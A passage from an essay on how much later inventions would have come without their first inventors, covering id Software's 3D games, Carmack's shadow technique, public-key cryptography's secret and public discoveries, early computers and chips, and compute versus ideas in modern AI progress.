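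The market was also a constraint. Americans had about 56 million PCs in 1991, but most were old or slow, and manufacturers worldwide sold only 3.7 million 386 machines in 1990. Few people in 1988 had a computer that could have run *Wolfenstein* well. If the prerequisites include enough buyers to pay for the work, the prerequisite date is closer to 1989 or 1990, and the game came two or three years later.

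A programmer could make *Wolfenstein* arrive much sooner, but no programmer could have done the same for decent virtual reality. In 1993 another company adapted *Wolfenstein* for a headset, and it flopped. Carmack, who later spent years working on headsets, told Sanglard that even with his present knowledge he doubted he could make virtual reality decent on the PCs of that time.

### How much later without id

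The answer depends on which of id's achievements we remove from history.

Defined most broadly, id's invention was a textured first-person world on a PC. Without id, the first would have been *Ultima Underworld* in March 1992, four months later. This estimate is about as reliable as such estimates get, because *Ultima Underworld* was a real game that did not depend on id's work. If neither team had existed, the wait would probably still have been short. Green's texture mapper was also used in Lerner's driving game *Car and Driver*, and Origin had its own in *Strike Commander*, a 1993 flight game. Miles credits Origin's texture mapper to an earlier LucasArts flight game and to articles in a programming magazine.

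*Underworld* was too slow for a fast textured action game. Neurath recalls that an early version usually ran at under ten frames a second on a 386, in a window that Church describes as a quarter of the screen. *Wolfenstein* filled nearly three times as much of the screen and was meant to run much faster. To triple the area and double the frame rate, *Underworld*'s program would have needed a machine six times as fast, which is 2.6 doublings, or about four to five years of hardware progress. That estimate is an upper limit, since a simple shooter could do without *Underworld*'s slopes, lighting and tilting view.

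Neurath's team could have cut those features and made a shooter of their own, but they preferred not to. Austin Grossman, an early employee of the studio whom Maher quotes, recalled that they asked themselves, "Why don't we just run around and shoot?", but cared more about simulating a world. Church thought technical progress in games "somewhat inevitable", and was prouder of *Underworld*'s design, which he felt few later games had followed.

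The best candidate to replace *Wolfenstein* is probably *Descent*, which reached shops almost three years later. Two programmers who had worked at Neurath's studio founded the company that made it, and they drew on flight simulators. By then, though, the industry had seen *Wolfenstein* and *Doom*, so *Descent* was not independent of id's work. Without those games, its makers might have taken longer or found no publisher. But *MIDI Maze* had shown in 1987 that people enjoyed chasing each other through a maze, and somebody was likely to try that with textures once PCs were fast enough. A delay of one to three years seems a reasonable estimate.

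The narrowest description of the invention is a mass-market shooter that people could play over a network and modify. Each element had a precedent. *MIDI Maze* linked 16 computers, and players had been building their own levels since at least *Lode Runner* in 1983. *Doom* combined these elements with speed and textures on the most common kind of computer. Its nearest rival was *Marathon*, which Bungie released for the Macintosh a year later, in December 1994. Bungie had already made a network game, *Minotaur*, in 1992, so it had its own reasons to make a networked shooter. But it also knew id's games, and the Macintosh had a small share of the market.

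Players' modifications make *Doom* particularly hard to replace, because id's support for them came from an unplanned experience with *Wolfenstein*. id had packed that game's files tightly to fit them on floppy disks, but players worked out the format and made their own levels and characters. Carmack says this persuaded id to make *Doom* easy to change. A rival without that experience might not have done the same. The whole combination could plausibly have arrived two to five years later, though five years is little better than a guess.

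| Description | id's game | Nearest rival | Was the rival independent of id? | Estimated delay without id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured first-person world on a PC | *Catacomb 3-D*, November 1991 | *Ultima Underworld*, March 1992 | Yes | 4 months |
| Fast textured action game | *Wolfenstein 3D*, May 1992 | *Descent*, early 1995 | Only in part | 1 to 3 years |
| Mass-market networked shooter that players can modify | *Doom*, December 1993 | *Marathon*, December 1994 | Only in part | 2 to 5 years |

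Using the many imitations of *Doom* as evidence would give a different and misleading answer, because their release dates measure how long it took to copy the game. LucasArts released *Dark Forces* in early 1995, about fourteen months after *Doom*, and *Duke Nukem 3D* followed in January 1996. Maher's *The Next Generation in Graphics, Part 1* recounts that rivals took *Doom* apart to see how it worked, and that Carmack explained his methods to almost anyone who asked, over his colleagues' objections. His openness may have shortened the copying time considerably.

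The longer delays in the table have little to do with mathematics. Several people could have written the necessary code in 1992, but they were making flight simulators and role-playing games. id's 2D *Commander Keen* games were earning good money, and PC Gamer's *id Software's second FPS only brought in $5,000* (2026) recounts how the company nearly stayed with 2D after *Catacomb 3-D*. In January 1992 the team had already started another *Keen*. Romero remembers that they dropped it for *Wolfenstein* after talking for about an hour. Four developers released the first version four months later.

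### Carmack's Reverse

A technique for rendering shadows also bears Carmack's name, although somebody else found it first. Carmack worked it out in 2000 while developing *Doom 3*.

An object in front of a lamp blocks the light from a region behind it, called a shadow volume. To decide whether a point on a wall is in shadow, a program can follow the line of sight from the player's eye to that point. It adds one whenever the line enters a shadow volume and subtracts one whenever it leaves. If the total is zero at the wall, the point is lit. In 1991, Tim Heidmann described how graphics hardware could keep this count for every pixel at once.

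The method fails when the player is standing in a shadow, because the line then begins inside a shadow volume and the count starts at the wrong number. Shadows would flicker or invert as the player walked through them. Carmack's program counts the shadow boundaries behind the wall instead of those between the eye and the wall. This works wherever the player stands, as long as every shadow volume is closed at both ends.

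William Bilodeau and Michael Songy, of the sound-card company Creative Labs, had found the same reversal in October 1998. In 1999 they presented it to developers and applied for a patent, and Sim Dietrich of the chip maker Nvidia also showed it to game programmers. By the usual account Carmack knew of none of this, which makes the technique a true multiple discovery, made independently about a year and a half apart. Cheap graphics cards had only just begun to include the special memory that the count requires, so many programmers met the same fault within a couple of years, much as astronomers found sunspots soon after the telescope appeared.

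The technique would have arrived on the same date even if Carmack had never worked on shadows. Programmers named it after him because he was famous and had described it openly. But Creative Labs had the patent, and in 2004 id agreed to support the company's sound technology in *Doom 3* in return for permission to use the method. When id released the game's source code in 2011, its lawyers were still worried about the patent, so Carmack had to rewrite a few lines to avoid the technique.

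## Computing inventions made twice in isolation

Carmack could easily have heard of the shadow method before he worked it out, because the programmers who found it first were showing it to people in his industry. Secrecy, war or a closed border kept other inventors from learning of an earlier discovery, so in those cases we can measure the independent gap fairly directly. The best example is public-key cryptography, which mathematicians working for the British government invented in secret a few years before Americans invented and published it.

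### Sharing a secret with a stranger

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the number or setting that scrambles and unscrambles the text. If every pair in a network needs its own key, a hundred people need 4,950 keys and a thousand need about half a million. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret in advance. The recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key unscrambles it. This relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering the primes from their product is far harder.

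Two people can also use such a calculation to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the 6th power, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7, does the same and sends her 11. Alice then raises 11 to the 6th power, Bob raises 15 to the 7th, and both divide by 17. They each get a remainder of 8, which is their key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages can't feasibly work out the key.

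### What GCHQ knew

James Ellis worked at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s, the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of encryption keys. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for an alternative because everyone thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about disguising speech. In that scheme, the person receiving a call added noise to the line that they could later subtract but an eavesdropper couldn't.

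Ellis described a digital equivalent in January 1970, in a secret report called *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*. The scheme used three look-up tables, the smallest of which would have had about 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Nobody could build tables that large, so the report proved only that such a system was possible in principle.

GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers spent the next three years looking for a practical version without success, according to *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008). Clifford Cocks joined the agency in 1973, after giving up a doctorate in number theory. Within six weeks a colleague described the problem to him, and that night he worked out a method based on multiplying primes. He told Chalkdust (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried. He wrote up the method in *A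 Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973.

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, wrote up a different method in January 1974. That autumn he simplified it into the key exchange that Alice and Bob used above, but he didn't write this version up until August 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), he explains he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he couldn't prove his method was secure.

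### What the Americans knew

Ralph Merkle came up with the idea in autumn 1974 as a student at Berkeley, when he needed a project for a course on computer security. Merkle recalls that the lecturer rejected his proposal, so he dropped the course and kept working on the idea. In his method, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each hiding a different key. Bob solves one at random and uses its key to send a test message, and Alice tries all the keys to find out which one he has.

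In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) calculates how long the puzzles take to solve. If each takes half a million guesses on average and a computer makes 10,000 guesses a second, Bob can solve the one he chose in less than a minute. An eavesdropper doesn't know which one that was, so must solve about half a million of them, which takes more than nine months. The method works, though this advantage is modest by cryptographers' standards.

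Whitfield Diffie, who was working with Martin Hellman at Stanford, wanted a way for strangers to talk privately and a digital signature that anyone could check but only one person could produce. In May 1975 he realised that a pair of keys would do both, though he had no practical way of making such a pair. Hellman found the key exchange in May 1976.

Diffie and Hellman published it that November in *New Directions in Cryptography*, which described the problem of building a full public-key system as "still largely open". Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT solved that problem within five months and issued *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems* on 4 April 1977. Their system, now called RSA after their initials, is nearly identical to the one Cocks had found.

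### The three gaps

Ellis's report came nearly five years before Merkle's proposal and more than five before Diffie's idea. Cocks was three years and four months ahead of the MIT team. Williamson thought of the key exchange about a year and a half before Hellman.

The last of these gaps is the least certain, because the autumn 1974 date depends on the memories of Williamson and his colleagues. If we count only documents, the Americans were first by two months, since the journal received Diffie and Hellman's manuscript on 3 June 1976. By the time Williamson wrote his paper, GCHQ knew that the two were working on the problem. But Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, reports that Ellis wrote a classified paper in July 1976 saying Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to reach a practical solution. Ellis evidently hadn't heard about the key exchange, so Williamson probably hadn't either.

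We also shouldn't treat the gaps as three separate observations, because Cocks was answering Ellis's question and the MIT team was answering Diffie and Hellman's. Rivest told Communications of the ACM that Diffie and Hellman's paper had stimulated his work. Without it, the MIT team might not have been thinking about the problem in 1977. Steve Bellovin of Bell Labs said similarly, in a New York Times article reprinted on UC Irvine's *ICS 54* (2000), that in cases like this "the answer is the easy part" and asking the question is hard. This fits Cocks only partly. He found his answer in one night, but his colleagues had been asked the same question and others had failed to answer it for three years. It also mattered that somebody put the question in mathematical terms to a number theorist.

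There is no sign that anyone at Stanford, Berkeley or MIT knew what GCHQ had done, but the Americans were less isolated from each other. Diffie told the New York Times that a friend at Berkeley had told him Merkle was looking for a way to let strangers communicate securely. Diffie persuaded the friend that it couldn't be done, then went back to thinking about the problem, and he doubts that he would have made his discovery otherwise. He learned nothing about Merkle's method, but the two discoveries, seven or eight months apart, were still not fully independent.

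The secret agencies also influenced the Americans by accident. In 1965 a friend wrongly told Diffie that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, encrypted telephone calls inside its own building, and he spent years wondering how that could work. In a *Communications of the ACM* Q&A, Hellman said that a new government encryption standard had made them think about trap doors, hidden weaknesses that only the designer can use, and that it was a small step from there to public-key cryptography.

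### Why GCHQ's lead changed so little

GCHQ considered using Cocks's method and decided that it was too expensive. Williamson estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce a 1,600-bit key. According to the Computer History Museum's *Rivest, Ron oral history*, early American attempts to sell RSA failed because computers weren't yet fast enough. Commercial products appeared in about 1985, and web browsers began to use public keys in the mid-1990s. If GCHQ had published in 1973, academic research might have started three years sooner, but ordinary users would probably have gained less time than that.

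GCHQ published nothing about its work on public-key cryptography until 1997. Cocks learned of RSA from an issue of Scientific American that he happened to read over lunch. GCHQ's work did not change the date when the public got public-key cryptography. GCHQ would not have released the methods if Diffie, Hellman and Merkle had all worked on something else, since it kept quiet for two decades even after others had published them.

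Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood the significance of what it had. That may be a little harsh, because GCHQ did study how to use it and shared it with its allies. But Ellis told Diffie when they met in 1982, "You did much more with this than we did." Ellis had set out to save money on distributing keys, whereas Diffie was also looking for a way to sign documents. Cocks says Ellis learned from the Americans' first paper how to prove who had sent a message, a problem that had worried GCHQ.

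### An attack that IBM kept secret

IBM also kept a discovery secret, but this one protected people who didn't know about it. In the early 1970s, the company designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government standard that had led Hellman to think about trap doors. The cipher's designers had already found a powerful attack on such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

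The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a few chosen bits. DES mixes in the key by flipping the same bits in both messages, so this step leaves the difference between them unchanged whatever the key is. The cipher then passes each message through small tables called S-boxes, which change the difference but make some output differences more likely than others. In one S-box, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker can follow the most likely differences through the cipher's 16 rounds and, with enough pairs, work out parts of the key.

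*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) disclosed that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the DES S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret because explaining them would have revealed the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the same method in 1988 and published it in 1990.

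IBM may have lengthened that gap, because DES was the cipher that outsiders most wanted to break and its S-boxes made the attack hard to notice. The attack worked much better on FEAL, a newer cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against FEAL in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the full method against a later version in 1990. Three groups found all or part of the method within about two years of each other, after more than a decade when nobody had published anything like it.

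*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack by Biham and Shamir that finds the key faster than trying every one, for versions of DES with up to 15 of the real cipher's 16 rounds. They later extended it to all 16, but that attack requires the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choice. So for 13 years before anyone published the attack, banks had been using a cipher that withstood it.

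### Computers and chips

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, finished the Z3 in Berlin in May 1941. It was a calculating machine made of telephone relays, and it followed a program punched into old film. Howard Aiken had proposed a similar machine at Harvard in 1937, about a year after Zuse began. IBM built it for him, ran test problems on it at the factory in 1943, and delivered it in early 1944. In Britain, the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers had the first Colossus working in December 1943. It was electronic and much faster, but its operators programmed it with switches and plugs for a single codebreaking job. Zuse was two to three years ahead, depending on which machine and date we choose.

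Telephone exchanges had been using relays for decades before any of these projects began, and Charles Babbage had designed a programmable calculator in the 1830s. Zuse seems not to have known about Babbage when he started, while Aiken admired Babbage. A lack of money and interest probably delayed the invention more than any missing part did. During the war, Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer proposed an electronic computer to the German authorities, who reportedly turned it down because they expected to win before it was ready.

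Bombing destroyed the Z3 in 1943, and the British and Americans learned nothing from it in time to affect their own machines. Colossus also had little direct influence, because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s. ENIAC influenced later computers more than any other early machine. The University of Pennsylvania unveiled it in February 1946, nearly five years after the Z3. Its designers discussed its faults openly, and other laboratories built on those discussions.

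The two inventions of the integrated circuit were closer together in time. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments wrote down the idea of making a whole circuit from one piece of semiconductor in July 1958 and had one working by September. Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor described his version in January 1959, six months after Kilby's first note and before Texas Instruments announced anything. Only commercial secrecy kept the two companies' work apart, and the British engineer Geoffrey Dummer had publicly predicted such a device in 1952.

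Kilby and Noyce solved different parts of the problem. Kilby connected the parts of his circuit with fine gold wires, which somebody had to attach by hand. Noyce printed metal connections onto the chip, using a process that his colleague Jean Hoerni had developed for transistors. Manufacturers could make Noyce's version in large numbers, and it is the ancestor of modern chips. A good estimate is that the idea would have arrived six months later without Kilby, but we can't infer from this how much later a chip that was cheap to make would have arrived without Noyce and Hoerni.

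### Two theorems on either side of the Cold War

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but quick to check. Diffie gives the example of choosing, from fishing rods of different lengths, a set that exactly fills a long tube. Such a problem is NP-complete if a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. It isn't obvious that any problem has this property.

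In May 1971, Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto presented a proof that NP-complete problems exist. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Leonid Levin proved much the same thing in Moscow. A Soviet journal received his paper in June 1972, 13 months after Cook's presentation, and published it in 1973, about two years after. The gap may have been shorter, because Levin had reportedly talked about his results before he submitted them. His work grew out of Soviet research on whether brute-force search can be avoided, and he dealt with finding a solution, while Cook asked only whether one exists.

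Cook's version spread much faster. Richard Karp at Berkeley read it and showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. By the mid-1970s textbooks had chapters on the subject, and Diffie looked through one of them for a problem that might make a good code. Levin's paper was two pages long and in Russian, and few people in the West knew about it until later in the decade. Without Cook, Western computer scientists might have waited much longer than 13 months for the idea.

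### A code that waited for its hardware

Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in messages sent over a noisy channel, in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT and in a 1962 paper. Hardly anyone used them for three decades. The sender adds extra bits so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. The receiver starts with a guess about each bit and an estimate of how reliable that guess is, checks the groups, and revises the guesses repeatedly until every group has an even number of ones.

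This took too much calculation for the equipment of the 1960s. David MacKay and Radford Neal studied the codes in the mid-1990s and showed that they came close to the theoretical limit on how much information a noisy channel can carry. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became roughly 90,000 times faster in those 33 years. But slow hardware explains only part of the delay. Michael Tanner extended Gallager's work in 1981, when chips were far better, and he too attracted little attention. Researchers became interested again only after a French team announced turbo codes in 1993. These codes also worked by repeatedly revising guesses, and they performed surprisingly well.

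After that, somebody would probably have found Gallager's codes within a few years even if he had never written about them, so he may have hastened their practical use very little. But he gave researchers in the 1990s a decoding method and a mathematical analysis to build on. His early publication also meant that nobody could patent the basic idea in the 1990s, which gave his codes an advantage over turbo codes when committees chose standards. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use codes of Gallager's type.

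### Why the gaps look short

| Invention | First | Next | Gap | Why the second inventor didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 | Nearly 5 years | State secrecy |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | State secrecy |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Hellman, May 1976 | About 1½ years | State secrecy |
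| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988–1990 | 14 to 16 years | Company and state secrecy |
| Programmable computer | Zuse, May 1941 | Aiken and Flowers, 1943–1944 | 2 to 3 years | War |
| Integrated circuit | Kilby, July 1958 | Noyce, January 1959 | 6 months | Commercial secrecy |
| NP-completeness | Cook, May 1971 | Levin, June 1972 | 13 months | Cold War |
| Low-density parity-check codes | Gallager, 1960–1962 | MacKay and Neal, mid-1990s | About 33 years | Neglect |

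The median gap is between two and three years, excluding Gallager's codes, which anyone could have read about. That figure can't be applied to computing inventions in general, because we can measure a gap only when there was a second inventor. The table therefore can't show how often nobody else would have made the invention.

Secrecy makes this problem worse. Ellis explains that agencies normally allow such histories only once they clearly have nothing more to gain from secrecy. GCHQ told its story 20 years after RSA became public, and IBM explained the design of DES four years after Biham and Shamir published. If an agency made a discovery in 1974 that nobody else has made since, it would still have good reason to hide it.

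Looking only at inventions that were made twice can mislead. Suppose each invention has a 10 per cent chance per year of being made again in one field, and a 2 per cent chance in another. After 20 years, the average gap among the inventions made again would be about seven years in the first field and nine in the second. Judged by those gaps alone, the two fields look nearly the same. But by the arithmetic that Clancy applied to abandoned ideas, only about 12 per cent of inventions in the first field would still have a single inventor, compared with 67 per cent in the second.

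## What set the dates of modern AI

Because GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret, we can measure how long the Americans took to reinvent it. AI offers few such cases, because its researchers have mostly published within months, moved between laboratories and read each other's papers as soon as they appeared. This makes it hard to tell how long any laboratory would have needed alone, even though we can easily see how fast one follows another.

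Many of the people building AI believe it was coming anyway. Carmack told Dallas Innovates in an *Exclusive Q&A* in early 2023 that he considers general AI "essentially inevitable". He meant a being on a computer that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, even if at first it was no cleverer than a toddler. He gave it about a 60 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 and a 95 per cent chance by 2050.

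Carmack thinks one person could write the program for general AI. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and he estimates that about 40 megabytes of it describe the brain. He therefore expects general AI to take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with 20 to 30 million for a web browser. A short program is quick to write and copy once somebody knows what to write, but it can still take a very long time to find, just as evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those 40 megabytes.

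Carmack also says that the big laboratories can reproduce each other's work "within a couple of months". His example was image generators, and in 2022 Google's Imagen followed OpenAI's DALL-E 2 by seven weeks. He thinks this happens because the laboratories all hire from the same pool of researchers, and he complains that this makes them think alike. If he is right, the number of laboratories is a poor guide to how replaceable each one is. Five laboratories with the same tastes will reach a fashionable idea at almost the same time, so removing one hardly matters, but all five may overlook an unfashionable idea. The race formulas would get both cases wrong because they assume that developers work independently.

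Dario Amodei, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs its rival Anthropic, makes the stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people learned to control fire. He thinks the recipe is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He expects that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

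The remark about fire concerns only whether AI would arrive, since fire preceded the transistor by hundreds of thousands of years. The claim "nearly as fast" is about the date shift and needs separate evidence. Amodei does think people can change some dates. He wants democracies to deny China advanced chips, which he expects would slow its AI development by a few years.

### When the chips for GPT-4 existed

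Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They do not show their working, but we can reconstruct a version of it.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training details. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 95 days. These figures are consistent with each other, since an A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and 25,000 of them running at a third of that speed would do 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. At around $12,500 each, the chips would have cost about $310 million. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, and its data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2021. A single buyer's order for 25,000 chips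 would have been about 5 per cent of that year's sales.

A more determined buyer could have made the date earlier. Nvidia's best chip in 2018, the V100, was about 40 per cent as fast, so the same job would have taken about 62,500 of them. They would have cost roughly $625 million, or a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. A rich government that somehow knew what GPT-4 would be worth could have bought them.

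Allowing for better training methods makes the date later. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that improved methods reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, a team using 2020 methods would have needed eight times as many A100s as OpenAI used. These would have cost $2.5 billion, more than a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. With 2021 methods, the chips would have cost about 8 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2021.

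Reasonable assumptions therefore put the prerequisite date anywhere from 2018 to 2021, and GPT-4 followed one to four years later. That gap is much shorter than Bitcoin's if we take the later date, and not very different if we take the earlier one. Revenue also "isn't a perfect proxy for shipped compute", as *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* warns. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue more than tripled within two quarters of its 2024 financial year, from $4.28 billion to $14.51 billion, and some of the increase came from higher prices.

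A more serious problem is that Nvidia's sales depended on earlier successes in AI. Customers bought its data-centre chips largely because neural networks had started to work, and Nvidia designed later chips with those customers in mind. Early movers therefore helped determine when the computing power for GPT-4 became available. If nobody had shown in 2012 that graphics chips could train excellent image-recognition programs, it would probably have become available later.

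### How much came from computing power

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them little by little until the program's outputs match a set of examples. In some of the first neural networks, every parameter was a physical part. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls a machine that stored its parameters in motorised dials, and calls the history of neural networks "inextricable from hardware".

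Yann LeCun's early work allows an unusually direct test of this. In 1989 he and his colleagues trained a network with about 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Training took three days on a workstation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022, and his laptop trained it in about 90 seconds. He then tried to improve it with research from the intervening 33 years, without making it bigger.

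| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| The original, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 82 |
| With about seven times as many training examples | 54 |
| With modern methods | 32 |
| With modern methods and more examples | 24 |

The modern methods removed about 60 per cent of the reconstruction's mistakes. They would have lengthened training in 1989 from three days to about twelve, so LeCun's team could have used them if anyone had thought of them. Hardware therefore does not explain why those improvements came late. But Karpathy soon ran out of improvements. He concluded that much further progress in 1989 would have required a bigger computer, because many later inventions help only in much larger networks. He also tried a small transformer, a modern design, and it did worse than the 1989 design.

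The same pattern appears in language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. All the improvements they tested together gave a gain of 7.9 times. Adding published estimates for the ones they could not test still gave less than 100 times.

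They found the missing gains depend on scale. The LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to compare all the words with each other at once. Both improve with more computing power, but the transformer improves faster.

Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old method and C^(−b) under the new one, where C is the computing power used in training and b is larger than a. To match the new method, the old one needs computing power proportional to C^(b/a), so the new method's advantage grows as C^(b/a − 1). If a were 0.08 and b were 0.10, the advantage would roughly triple with every hundredfold increase in C.

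Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of 7.9 times for the transformer at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. They put it at about 77 times for the amounts of computing that developers used in 2017. Extending the trend to 2023 gave these results:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text | 3.7 times |
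| All other changes counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | About 3,360 times |

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and a small error in either exponent would change the result greatly. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning transformers than large LSTMs. But the direction of the effect fits Karpathy's experience, so estimates that assume the same proportional gain at every scale can mislead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* makes that assumption in its main estimate of progress and discusses how the result could change without it.

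If a good idea is worth little until computers can use it, inventing it early may not bring its benefits any sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* considers an extreme case in which better methods add nothing until developers have enough computing power to use them. Even if AI invented better methods overnight, any gains from them would then have to wait for more chips.

Scarce computing power also makes good ideas hard to recognise. Anyone who compared a transformer with an LSTM only on a small machine would have seen a useful improvement, but not a reason to rebuild the field around it. This is a problem for Carmack's own plan, which is to use the $20 million he raised to find about half a dozen missing insights through small experiments before spending heavily on chips. Some of those insights might look useless at that scale.

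Comparing finished models also suggests that computing power mattered most at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to separate the effects of computing power, progress shared by the whole field, and each company's own methods. The computing power behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while shared progress over roughly the same period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. They attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to computing power.

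Ideas mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Some companies were up to 61 times more efficient than the typical small developer. Efficiency also varied by a factor of about 40 between the better and worse models within companies, so a company's methods do not guarantee a good result.

The two studies share an author, Neil Thompson, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The study by Mertens and colleagues also covers only the period up to early 2025, when developers were beginning to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Even if computing power explains most of the progress, that progress is not automatic, because somebody has to decide to pay for the computing power. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told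 Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai* that Google's cloud business gives up revenue so that Google's researchers can have the chips.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения (2026)*, a Russian news report, summarises an account of Google DeepMind's progress that the company published in October 2026. AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but humans still had to edit about 88 per cent of changes. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase in pace was not statistically significant. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more computing power rather than to AI speeding up research.

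Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different explanation. He said AI was driving the recent leap in capabilities by helping to build its successors, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). The company had released more models by then, so both statements could be true. The October account is better evidence because it includes measurements, which the interview lacks.

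Computing power alone was not enough, even at Google. The company announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 for release in June but reportedly abandoned it, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. An analyst estimated that training such a model can cost up to $400 million.

### Second inventors in deep learning

Most of the central ideas in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had a second inventor within a few years.

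Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error, starting from the output and moving backwards. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general calculation in Finland in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed it independently in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Werbos published its application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker and LeCun each described similar methods in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. If any one of them had not worked on it, backpropagation would still have arrived at about the same time.

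| Idea | Earlier work | Next | Gap | Was the second independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation in neural networks | Werbos, 1982 | Parker and LeCun, 1985 | About 3 years | Apparently |
| Winning image contests with networks trained on graphics chips | Dan Cireşan and colleagues, May 2011 | AlexNet, September 2012 | 16 months | Only in part |
| Networks with a hundred or more layers | Highway networks, May 2015 | ResNet, December 2015 | 7 months | Largely |
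| Attention for choosing relevant information | Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues, September 2014 | DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, October 2014 | 7 weeks | Largely |
| Training a language model on general text, then adapting it | Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder, January 2018 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 5 months | Only in part |
| A language model with over 100 billion parameters | OpenAI's GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months | No |

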